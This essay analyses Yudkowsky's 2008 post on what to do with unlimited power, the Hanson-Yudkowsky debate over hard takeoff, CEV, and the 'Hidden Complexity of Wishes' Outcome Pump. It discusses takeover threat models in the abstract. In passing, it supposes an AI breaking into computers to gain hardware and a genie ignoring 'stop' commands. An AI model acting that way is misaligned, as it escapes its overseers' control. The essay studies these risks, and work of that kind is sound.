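# Yudkowsky's "Not Taking Over the World": what to do with unlimited power

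## Why Yudkowsky asked what one would do with unlimited power

"Not Taking Over the World" is a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published on 15 December 2008. It asks his co-blogger, the economist Robin Hanson, what he would do with unlimited power, if someone gave it to him, to avoid taking over the world. Yudkowsky was responding to Hanson's accusation that he wanted to take over the world himself, which came out of a month of argument about how advanced AI would arrive.

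Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, after training in physics and philosophy and working for nine years as a computer researcher. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, which was a group blog until LessWrong was founded in 2009, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page. Hanson opened the debate there on 12 November 2008, and the two men posted almost daily until the middle of December. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which reprints the posts with some of the comments the two men left under them.

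On 18 November Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on despite their heated exchange. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over a scenario in which a single hand-coded program goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

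### One AI or a whole economy

That scenario is called a hard takeoff, or "foom" among the debaters, in which one AI improves itself very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability. On 2 December, Yudkowsky explained the mechanism by comparing two bond investors. One keeps the investment constant and earns returns along a straight line, y = mt. The other spends the returns on more bonds, which gives dy/dt = my, whose solution is the compound-interest exponential, y = e^(mt). He argued that until now, whatever did the improving had stayed roughly constant. Natural selection put steady pressure on brains, and human brains of a fixed design then improved technology. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms, however, improves the thing that is doing the improving. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to fade out or to accelerate rapidly. A smooth middle course would need diminishing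 returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

He also considered factors other than self-improvement that could speed up an AI's takeoff. Brain size in the human line grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into them. A week sounds absurdly short to a human, but a 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential steps in that time. His argument would hold equally well if the takeoff lasted two years.

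Hanson had begun with a parable about a company he called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Despite this exceptional head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson argued that a few key insights are never enough, because most tools also depend on thousands of small insights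 that a large community of builders and users works out over time.

Yudkowsky accepted the history but drew a different lesson from it. He argued that Engelbart's tools did not help with the most important part of the work, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart expected easier typing and editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's labour spent struggling with the typewriter, the true gain would be 2%. A small team also gets nearly all the progress it uses from outside. If it creates 1% of that progress itself, a 50% boost to its own work adds half a percent overall. Yudkowsky wrote that this would change if the UberTool were itself a mind and could take over the intellectual labour that the outside world now performs.

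That reply seems fair. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a lead in tools does not build on itself while people still do the thinking, but it is weak evidence about a tool that thinks. Yudkowsky, however, had little historical evidence of his own. His precedents for such a sharp break were the first replicating molecule and the arrival of human intelligence, and Hanson saw no reason to accept them as the right comparison for an AI project.

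Hanson thought the record of past jumps in growth suggested that another was due, perhaps within a century, after which the economy might double every week to every month. His best guess was that emulations of human brains running on computers, or "ems", would arrive before hand-coded AI. But he doubted that the gains would be concentrated in one place. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular ones. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers share standards, sell to each other and leak information, then the whole sector grows together and no project gets far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would have to find deep architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty such insights, each doubling the system's power, would multiply it by about a million. Hanson estimated that taking over the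 world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, so a million was "nowhere near enough". Yudkowsky disputed this calculation. He envisioned some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude that would give the AI molecular nanotechnology, with further growth after that.

### What a winner could do with the lead

If Yudkowsky was right about the takeoff, one AI would at some point have the option of becoming a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the top level of the world that no rival can challenge. A singleton need not be a machine or a dictator. Yudkowsky's examples on 30 November included a federated world government with its own military, and a kind of operating system for the galaxy whose master account is controlled by an 80% majority vote. He also wrote that whether a technology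 gives this option to whoever gets there first is a fact about the technology, and doesn't determine whom the winner will harm.

Yudkowsky was more frightened of the alternative to a singleton, a universe with many powers that could attack one another. He expected them to use up most of the universe's resources on defence and on a race to grab what was left. He had taken this picture from Hanson's own papers on space colonisation, so Hanson could hardly call it far-fetched. Hanson conceded that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he worried about the fight it might take to create one.

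Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI, his term for a very powerful AI whose final goals are good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had explained "Friendly" simply as "benevolent". He had to defend the distinction between power and conduct during the debate, when Hanson used "unfriendly" on 16 November for a competitor that dominates all the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than every rival could still be quite Friendly, provided it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do.

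### The charge: a God made by a few geniuses

Hanson made the charge most fully on 9 December, in a post called "Two Visions of Heritage", where he compared what each of the two forecasts would pass on to the future. He must have used the post's most memorable phrase, "a God to rule us all", earlier, because Yudkowsky had complained about it the day before.

In his own account, the present generation has inherited an enormous stock of innovations, in cells and minds and in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced most of them piece by piece, and they carry values as well as knowledge. The next generations will add to the stock, and values will keep changing as they do. People who survive from the present era might live on at the margins as "ancients". Future people would enforce limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and those rights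 would leave the survivors a tiny but ample fraction of an immense income.

Hanson then described Yudkowsky's vision as he understood it. A small team of geniuses, probably alive today, works out how minds function and builds an AI that grows with little warning until it rules everything. Because the AI reinvents what it needs from scratch, it can wipe out the rest of the inheritance more thoroughly than the biblical flood. It spares only what its makers told it to love, which Hanson supposed would be themselves, their descendants and associates, and their values. If the makers were wise, their God loves those things forever, but if they were foolish, the universe turns into a random horror. Hanson called this vision a saga in which the fate of everything depends on a few heroes, and the other vision a dry account of impersonal forces.

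In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint under the post, Yudkowsky said that this did not represent his views "even poorly". He then asked about Hanson's half of the comparison: if values keep changing, would any change strike Hanson as a disaster? He also asked what Hanson valued that he expected almost any future creature to bring about, even if hardly anyone wanted it for its own sake. Hanson gave an example of a change he could live with: ems who are only mildly upset at dying, because many recent copies of them are still alive. He added that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wished it to be.

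That last remark shows how much the two were talking past each other. Hanson's vision is a forecast, which he felt no obligation to endorse, but he judged Yudkowsky's as a plan that people could be blamed for. A fair comparison would require asking both men what future they would choose if it were up to them.

### What Yudkowsky said he wanted

Two days later Yudkowsky replied with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions that deliberately left out the justifications. He wrote that a takeoff goes wrong by default. In that scenario, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values drift until it is clever enough to protect them, when they become permanent. In the case he hoped for, the builders understand the AI well enough to guarantee that its values survive a billion rewrites of its own code.

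Yudkowsky insisted, to the point of exasperation, that the programmers must not write in libertarianism, socialism, making people happy, or anything else they think is a good idea. He wanted the AI to work instead from the reflective equilibria of the whole human species. A person's reflective equilibrium is the state their values would reach after full reflection, when their judgments and principles fit together. He had set out this scheme in 2004 as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, where those wishes agree.

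Yudkowsky called himself strongly individualistic, and said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and did things on his behalf. He imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world that runs by better rules, then fading into the background and vanishing once nobody needed it. But he ruled this out as a design because it was only one human mind's idea, and programming it in would have violated his own principle.

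This answers part of Hanson's charge. Yudkowsky never denied that one AI might end up with decisive power, and he hoped that any such AI would be one its builders had prepared well. But he denied that the builders would fill it with their own private loves. He saw three possible explanations for why Hanson still spoke of a God: Hanson expected something very different from human reflective equilibrium, or thought the project was bound to fail and produce a paternalistic ruler, or had not read all the relevant posts. Yudkowsky thought the last most likely. He left out a simpler possibility, that Hanson understood the scheme and still counted choosing the procedure as choosing the outcome. Hanson later said roughly this in the comments.

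### The conditional that opens the post

By 15 December the forecast and the moral charge had become badly confused with each other, and Yudkowsky began by separating them with a conditional. He says that if a hard takeoff happens, and if the builders have enough insight and precision to specify the AI's goals, which almost everyone who tried would automatically fail to do, then it "takes some work" to find a way not to take over the world.

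The world's future depends on what the builders want only if both suppositions hold. Without the takeoff, the builders live in Hanson's world of competitors, customers and courts, and they can leave the world alone by going about their business. If the takeoff comes but they cannot specify the AI's goals, the AI takes over the world for purposes that nobody chose. If both suppositions hold, even a modest-sounding instruction, such as to protect every existing government and otherwise keep out of the way, would make all of those governments permanent.

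Hanson could answer this conditional question while still thinking the takeoff very improbable. Yudkowsky himself thought the second supposition unlikely too, since he expected a takeoff to produce an unFriendly AI by default. He had been seeking such an answer for two weeks. On 30 November he asked whether Hanson had a "line of retreat", an idea of what he would do if a winner-take-all technology turned out to be real, however small he thought the chance. Hanson replied that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win it, for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky objected that this was not a retreat, because it assumed the war. Asking about unlimited power removes that assumption, since someone who has it has nobody left to defeat.

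He also used the opening to answer a suspicion about motive. Hanson thought the drama of the takeoff story was a likely source of bias, and had remarked that the scenario was flattering to would-be Einsteins. Yudkowsky admitted that he told himself a dramatic story, but said it had no final battle of good against evil. The danger in his story was his own mistakes, in a field where every idea he came up with would turn out to be wrong.

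Setting aside rivals and technical failure leaves the question of what would be worth doing. Yudkowsky (2008) took up this question in his next posts, "Visualizing Eutopia", published on 16 December, and "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", published the next day. These led into Fun Theory, the series he wrote that December and January on what would make a life worth living once hardship is optional.

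## The excuses that unlimited power removes

Yudkowsky considers the answers Hanson could give to avoid saying what he would do with unlimited power. Whenever an answer depends on a limit, Yudkowsky removes that limit. Eventually the holder of the power can act without side effects and is free of the known laws of physics, though he must still deal in finite numbers. He can no longer say "I had to" or "I wanted to help, but I couldn't". His only remaining excuse for not helping is that he shouldn't, which Yudkowsky thinks is harder to establish.

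### Doing nothing

Yudkowsky uses the problem of evil to argue against the null action, the obvious way not to take over the world, which means using none of the power. In the version traditionally attributed to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, a god who wants to prevent evil but can't is not omnipotent, and a god who can prevent it but doesn't want to is malevolent. Someone who receives unlimited power and ignores it is in the position of the malevolent god, because he could have cured the sick and saved the dying but didn't.

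Yudkowsky also quotes Peter Norvig, co-author with Stuart Russell of a well-known AI textbook. The blog post gives the line as "Refusing to act is like refusing to allow time to pass," and the 2013 book corrects "act" to "bet". In the original passage, quoted in *Bayesians Say the Cutest Things* (2009), Russell and Norvig discuss the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's argument that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose money. They answer the objection that one could refuse to bet by saying that every action, including inaction, is a kind of bet. So the holder of unlimited power can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't follow that letting people die is as bad as killing them.

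Calling the null action "malevolent" would take a moral premise on which philosophers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree. Those opponents may find "malevolent" too strong a word. But they too usually expect a reason for failing to rescue someone, such as danger or expense to the rescuer, and unlimited power removes such reasons. The null action is therefore hard to defend on either view, unless the help itself would be wrong.

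Yudkowsky then partly withdraws the charge. Murderers would still be responsible for their murders, he says, and it stretches ordinary language to say that someone took over the world by doing nothing to it. Such a person can still be responsible for what he allows without ruling anyone. This fits what Yudkowsky had told Hanson in the comments under *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he rejected the idea that choosing not to control people is a way of controlling them.

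Yudkowsky also accepts one reason for abstaining. If someone does nothing because he doesn't trust himself not to destroy the world, Yudkowsky would sigh and tell him he did the right thing. More power doesn't weaken this excuse, because it concerns the holder's judgment, not his strength. Hanson's own answer relies on the same excuse.

### Enemies, side effects and the AI itself

Rulers often justify harsh measures by pointing to their enemies. A ruler with unlimited power has no need to crush his enemies, so in Yudkowsky's view he has no excuse for treating them with less than the utmost consideration. Such a ruler also cannot claim that he must watch or restrain people in case they rebel, and if he does so anyway, he is just a tyrant who enjoys power.

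This applies to threats to the holder, but less to threats between other people. A holder who can't be overthrown might still watch a violent man to protect the man's neighbours. The holder could perhaps make it impossible to injure the neighbours instead, but that would restrain the violent man in another way. The holder still has to decide how much freedom to take from one person for another's sake.

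Yudkowsky next supposes that the holder can use the power with unlimited precision, and so can't cite side effects as an excuse. His example is Fred the Deranged, who spends all day giving himself electric shocks. A legislator might say that a law protecting everyone's rights has to protect Fred's right to do this. Real laws are general partly because exceptions are hard to draft and easy to abuse. With unlimited precision, the holder could protect the rights of everyone except Fred, and so has to decide whether Fred ought to have this right. The holder may well decide that he should, on the ground that people deserve equal treatment. Yudkowsky doesn't argue that Fred should lose the right, only that the holder can't settle the matter by pointing to the clumsiness of law.

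A builder might also try to shift responsibility to the AI. He might say that any intelligence pursues its own interests, so the AI will simply be a "Ricardian trading partner" for humanity, a reference to the economist David Ricardo's point that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Or he might say that humanity has passed on the torch and its future is out of his hands. Yudkowsky removes both excuses by supposing that the programmers understand consciousness well enough to guarantee that the AI isn't sentient. It has no pleasure, pain or interest in itself, and it could be a device that just gives people things. If the holder of the power wants a new person to exist, he must create one on purpose and show that doing so is right.

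This is the most demanding of the stipulations. It supposes a solution to the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why there is subjective experience at all. It also requires guarantees both that the AI feels nothing and that its goals don't conflict with ours, since a machine that feels nothing might still pursue conflicting goals. Builders who couldn't give the first guarantee would have to consider what they owed the AI, and if they couldn't give the second, they would face a rival. The thought experiment removes this excuse, but a real project might be justified in raising it.

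### More of everything, or somebody else's decision

The holder might also answer that they want more of something, such as intelligence or people. In what he calls his reckless youth, Yudkowsky himself thought it might be good to upgrade a mind immediately to the highest intelligence the available hardware allowed. Then he imagined infinite computing power and realized that a mind could keep growing forever, so becoming as smart as possible couldn't be the purpose of life. He then asked, for the first time, what rate of increase would be best for the person living through it.

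He applies the same reasoning to population. Someone who would create a quadrillion people has to say why not a quintillion, and someone who would create 3↑↑↑3 has to say why not 3↑↑↑↑3. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers, in which each added arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3³ = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is a tower of three 3s, 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
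- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 3s.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 repeats the triple-arrow operation in turn, and is too large for any comparable description.

The holder can't create "as many as possible", because whatever finite number he chooses, he could have chosen a larger one. That is a difficulty for anyone who wants to maximise population, but it doesn't show that extra happy lives are worthless. Someone could still hold that a quintillion are better than a quadrillion and settle for some enormous number. But the number wouldn't be a complete answer, because they would still have to say what makes one of those lives worth living. Yudkowsky's Fun Theory posts discuss that question.

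Finally, the holder might say that it isn't his place to decide and that he leaves it up to others. Yudkowsky replies that he is then responsible for the consequences of that decision too, and should at least explain how it differs from doing nothing. If "leaving it to others" means leaving power with those who already have it, it doesn't differ, since kings keep their subjects and prisoners stay in prison. If it means giving everyone a say, the holder has changed the world a great deal, and he must first decide such things as whether children vote and whether a majority can decide what happens to a minority. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is one detailed proposal for leaving it to others, and it has to answer questions like these.

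Yudkowsky may overstate the responsibility here. A person who lets others decide about their own lives isn't normally to blame for everything those others then do. But whoever delegates is still responsible for the procedure and for results they could easily have foreseen, so delegating is a use of the power.

### Hanson's ring

Hanson replied in the comments with a scenario based on Tolkien, in which a dozen people surround the one ring of power and whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. Hanson said that if he thought no deal was possible and somebody was about to take the ring, he would grab it himself, provided he thought he would use it better than the likely winner. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, work out whom to ask for advice, and listen to their advice.

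Yudkowsky pointed out that in his question Hanson already had the ring, so he wasn't asking whether Hanson would take it. He called taking advice "still something of an evasion", because the advisers would need something to say, and asked what Hanson would advise himself to do. Hanson answered that he had no complaint about Yudkowsky's plans for such a ring, only about the attention the scenario drew from others. Yudkowsky then supposed that the economist Tyler Cowen had the ring and Hanson was one of his advisers. Hanson said he would advise "no sudden moves" and careful thought before doing anything. He couldn't say what he would conclude, because if he could, he wouldn't need to do the thinking. He wondered whether they could put the problem off until it appeared, since it was unlikely and working out an answer now would take a great deal of effort.

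Yudkowsky had a point, because Hanson never named anything he would want the ring to do. But the complaint is awkward for Yudkowsky's own position, since CEV is also a procedure for finding an answer. Hanson's advice is to temporarily refuse to do anything drastic, which is different from the null action. It relies on the excuse Yudkowsky had already accepted, that a person may not trust his own judgment.

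Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about when the thinking can happen. Hanson imagines an owner who puts the ring on and then deliberates. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the builders must specify the AI's goals before it becomes powerful, and it may be too late to correct them afterwards. They could build an AI that waits while they think, but they would have to specify the waiting correctly too. If Yudkowsky is right about the takeoff, some of the laborious thinking has to happen before the AI becomes powerful.

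### What waiting costs

Another commenter, James Miller, objected that about 100 people die every minute. At that rate, about 3 million people would die during a three-week pause.

A commenter, Douglas_Reay, wanted the AI to help people become better at deciding, in small and safe steps, until they could choose their own future. He thought this could be worth the delay even if the AI could have reached the same choice weeks sooner. He compared it to house hunting, where a person who finds the perfect house and moves in is better off than someone forced into the same house by a well-meaning authority.

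He estimated the death toll by dividing a population of 7 billion by a lifespan of 70 years, which gives 100 million deaths a year, or about 5.8 million in three weeks. This is nearly twice the figure from Miller's rate. The method assumes a constant population with equal numbers at every age, but the real population is younger, so fewer people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses 170,000 deaths a day for the world today, which comes to about 3.6 million in three weeks.

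Douglas_Reay then asked what would make up for the loss. If half of humanity would each give up six weeks of life for a share in the decision, he said, it evens out. His numbers do balance if each death costs a full 70 years:

- The deaths cost 5.8 million × 70 years, or about 21 billion weeks of life.
- Half of humanity would give 3.5 billion × 6 weeks, which is also 21 billion weeks.

Seventy years is too much for most people who die today, since they are old, but far too little if the power could abolish ageing. Another commenter, TheOtherDave, illustrated the problem by supposing that the decision had a 50% chance of extending the average life to a thousand years, and that he had a 1% chance of dying during a six-week wait. His expected loss was then 0.01 × 0.5 × 52,000 weeks, or 260 weeks of life rather than six.

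If each person who dies loses 1,000 years of life, the deaths in Douglas_Reay's estimate add up to about 300 billion lost weeks, and half of humanity would have to give up about 86 weeks each to balance them. At Miller's lower death rate, it would be about 45 weeks each. Eighty-six weeks is the same fraction of a thousand-year life as six weeks is of a seventy-year one, about a sixth of one percent. Whether it is a worse trade depends on whether people would give up a fixed number of weeks for a say in the future or a fixed share of the life ahead of them. Douglas_Reay suggested using the first ten minutes, during which about 2,000 people would die by his count, to have the AI look up how many people care about this and how strongly.

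His second argument didn't depend on what people would pay. If humanity might spread to a million planets and last a million years, then even a 1% chance of making that future 1% better outweighs a year's delay on one planet by a hundred million to one. TheOtherDave replied that the same reasoning applies just as well to the risks of waiting, since even a one-in-ten-billion chance that the device for releasing the AI breaks in the meantime is an enormous expected loss. The size of the future makes the daily deaths small by comparison, but it doesn't show that waiting is safer.

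Bostrom had set out this trade-off in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003. Each year's delay in colonising the universe loses an extremely large number of possible happy lives, but he argued that standard utilitarians should maximise the chance that colonisation eventually happens, not its speed. If the universe stayed usable for a billion years, for example, one year's delay would lose about a billionth of the total, so raising the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth up to ten million years of waiting. On this view, Hanson could think for a very long time, provided that thinking made a disaster less likely.

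In his 2026 paper, however, Bostrom counted only the interests of people who already exist, and they can't wait millions of years. He assumed they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death forever. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

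That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom let the risk fall over time as safety research advanced, he found that under many assumptions it was best to develop the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it, often for months or a few years. He expected safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and then to slow down. This comes close to Hanson's advice to take the ring and then make no sudden moves, but it limits how long the owner should go on thinking.

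In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. His objection has some force, because an analysis that leaves out future generations leaves out most of what an extinction would destroy. The forum version of the paper acknowledges that other important factors would bear on the best timeline, and that the analysis counting future people might never get done. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter defended the narrow view as a possible part of a more complex and plausible one. The 97% is therefore best read as a measure of how much the living stand to gain, not as a risk anyone should accept on behalf of everybody.

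### When the power is only very large

None of these losses apply to the person in Yudkowsky's question. A commenter called Uni pointed out that someone with unlimited power could freeze the world, except for himself and whatever he needs, and think for as long as he liked. Others in the thread proposed turning back time or bringing back the dead, though one of them added that some of the dead wouldn't want it. The question allows all of this because Yudkowsky had lifted the laws of physics. Miller's 100 deaths a minute are a reason to hurry only if the power has limits.

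Uni went further and asked how anyone could have unlimited power without unlimited knowledge. If the holder could simply make himself know what to do, self-distrust would no longer be an excuse either. Another commenter, Houshalter, replied that the question was an analogy for building a Friendly AI, where people with only human intelligence have to decide what an enormously powerful machine should do. Making himself smarter first wouldn't avoid the problem, because the change might alter the holder's personality or values, and he would have to decide which changes to accept before he had the wisdom he hoped to gain.

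The stipulations therefore give a person unlimited power but only ordinary understanding, which is an odd combination. Real builders would be limited in both. One commenter called an AI with nanotechnology a "Big Huge Stick", which is still bound by physics and can control more only by intruding more. Another objected that large but finite power is a much harder case, because every excuse becomes a real choice again. The owner would have to decide whether to watch for conflicts and whether to let others follow the same path to power.

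This objection is right, and it means that several of Yudkowsky's steps fail as advice to an actual project. If a second AI could destroy the first and everyone it protects, monitoring other laboratories doesn't prove that a project loves tyranny. If exceptions to a rule cause mistakes, there is good reason to give Fred the same rights as everybody else. With limited resources, a project must also choose between more people and better lives.

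An owner with finite power would have to use some of it even to wait. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving to less scrupulous developers and a control apparatus pushing the future in a totalitarian direction. An owner who followed Hanson's advice would have to stop rivals from making sudden moves of their own. TheOtherDave suggested having the AI suspend death until people had decided, which would make waiting less harmful, but he worried about forcing survival on those who would have refused it. Bostrom's model gives the idea some support, since the best pause is longer when ordinary death rates are lower.

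Imagining unlimited power still helps separate reasons based on limits from reasons based on values. Yudkowsky said that imagining an unlimited amount of ice cream forced him to ask what he would do with any of it. A government that monitors its citizens could similarly ask whether it would still want to monitor them if nobody could threaten anyone. If not, it accepts the monitoring only for the sake of safety and should end it when the danger passes. If so, it has reasons other than the danger. The government can't use this exercise to decide how much monitoring to do today, because the best policy for a world without threats may be disastrous in a world with them.

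## Granting wishes, extrapolating them, or setting rules

Yudkowsky ends the post with his question to Hanson and doesn't answer it himself. In other writings, he and others suggested what someone with unlimited power could do instead of ruling. The holder could grant people's wishes, or work out what they would wish for on reflection and act on that. Other options are to improve the rules everyone lives under and then withdraw, or to keep the power for a while and hand it back in stages.

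### Granting wishes

The simplest use of the power is to give people what they ask for, but people have told stories warning against this for thousands of years. *AIs as Modern Genies* retells some of them, including the myth of Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth and withers but can't die.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called an AI a "genie" if it carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range goals without waiting for commands. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, the same chapter covers oracles, which only answer questions.

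Bostrom thought the difference between a genie and a sovereign was shallower than it seems. A genie does nothing until a person asks, which makes it look like the better choice for someone who doesn't want to rule. But a very powerful genie would have to follow the intention behind a command, because one that took the words literally might kill everybody. Builders could also give a sovereign the goal of doing whatever they would have told a genie to do, and it would then behave like a genie. If a genie can predict its owner's next command, it's unclear what anyone gains by making it wait. The owner can't rely on a "stop" command either, because the genie will ignore it if its final goal has become to finish the previous command.

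Bostrom argued that genies and sovereigns differ mainly in which safety precautions suit them and in who ends up with power. Builders can try to limit a genie's ambitions, but not a sovereign's. But a genie gives enormous power to whoever commands it, while a sovereign could be designed to give no person or group special influence. A sovereign might therefore leave its makers with less power than a genie would.

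Yudkowsky illustrated the trouble with literal wishes in an earlier post, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", using an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that can reset time. The user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until one outcome stands. If an outcome would normally have probability p, and its reset probability is r, its final probability is proportional to p(1 − r). Setting r at 99% for heads and 1% for tails makes a fair coin land tails 99 times out of 100.

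In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Pressing the device's Regret Button makes a reset almost certain, but this only steers events towards futures in which nobody presses it, and a burning beam kills the user before they can press it. If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

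Each correction rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The user cares about the mother's health and state of mind as well as her location, and about anyone who might die rescuing her. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared the user's whole morality wouldn't need to hear the wish, which is close to Bostrom's point about genies that can predict commands.

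One commenter replied that people escape from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. The formula supports this, because if ordinary rescues are 10,000 times as likely as explosions, an explosion is the more likely result only if its chance of avoiding a reset is more than 10,000 times a rescue's. A mild wish is therefore much safer than the story suggests, but it achieves little that wouldn't have happened anyway. Using great power to get an extreme result doesn't have this safety.

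Another commenter argued that a superintelligent AI would know what the user meant, so its builders could simply program it to do that. In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said that the story was about how much information an AI's goals must contain, never about what an AI could understand or predict. An AI could know exactly why the user was horrified without any goal that made the horror matter. "Do what I mean" is a reasonable goal, but the builders still have to find a way to make the AI pursue it.

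Even a genie that understood and cared would have trouble serving everybody at once. Billy Brown, a commenter on "Not Taking Over the World", argued that giving each individual whatever they want would destroy every form of collectivism and traditionalism, and that people who valued those ways of life would curse the person responsible. Another commenter, Strange7, answered that anyone who wanted to live under such a system still could. Someone who would "rather stand in the People's Turnip-Requisitioning Queue" than have free candy could join the queue, and someone who wanted to watch millions of others queue could have a private world full of simulated people.

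That works for those who want a way of life for themselves. It works less well for a community whose members want to share their way of life with their neighbours and pass it on to their children, since the genie offers every neighbour and child other ways to live. A simulated congregation wouldn't satisfy a believer who cares about real people. Granting wishes one at a time settles this conflict in favour of individual choice, so the holder has decided an important question that he may have meant to leave open.

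Uni, the commenter who had suggested freezing the world, proposed altering everybody's mind so that they would always be happy and approve of whatever the holder did. Another commenter, nshepperd, replied that the proper test was whether people would hate the plan if they heard about it beforehand and could see the result. On that test, approval the holder produces by altering minds does not count. But people's present reactions can also rest on ignorance, and CEV is an attempt to correct for that without simply replacing their values.

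### Extrapolating wishes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, began with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. CEV applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI builds a model of people's minds, detailed or approximate, and estimates what they would want under four idealising conditions:

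- They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler method after another week's thought.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI doesn't count the killing as part of his volition.
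- They have "grown up farther together", so the AI must model how people would influence one another and not only what each would think alone.

People also have a say in the method, because the AI should leave out any desire that they wouldn't want it to count.

The AI then looks for coherence, by which Yudkowsky meant strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions without strong opposition. He didn't intend a majority vote, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes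 that already exist.

Later in the same document he had second thoughts about these rules, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He decided that CEV should be an "initial dynamic", a starting process for finding out what people want to replace it with. They might choose a legislature, a different AI, or no replacement at all, in which case the system would shut itself down.

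Where people's volitions diverge, or depend on choices they haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

Two of the aims Yudkowsky set for CEV are directly relevant to Hanson's charge. One was to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny, since the programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The other was to give people no motive to fight over the AI. To explain the second, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would reject advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would accept and that they could follow too, such as to extrapolate beyond the programmer's present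 beliefs and to include everyone.

The argument is appealing, but it works only for people who admit they might be wrong about fundamentals. A believer who is certain of a revelation has no reason to accept a procedure that might overrule it. Yudkowsky restricted the claim to projects with this kind of caution, and said he didn't know whether two such projects would still have something to fight over.

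### Between doing nothing and ruling

CEV would amount to doing nothing only if humanity turned out to want nothing in common, or wanted to be left alone. If almost everyone, on reflection, would want an end to ageing or to some disease, the AI would end it. Yudkowsky guessed, though, that people would want only "emergency first aid" from the AI and would prefer to do most of civilisation's work themselves.

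CEV also differs from ordinary rule because the programmers don't decide what the AI will do. They may refuse to switch it on, or let a "Last Judge" see the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. But they mustn't adjust a running CEV to suit themselves. Yudkowsky counted such adjustments as taking over the world: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Even a veto gives the programmers some control if they can keep trying new designs until they like the result, so he suggested a limit of about three attempts.

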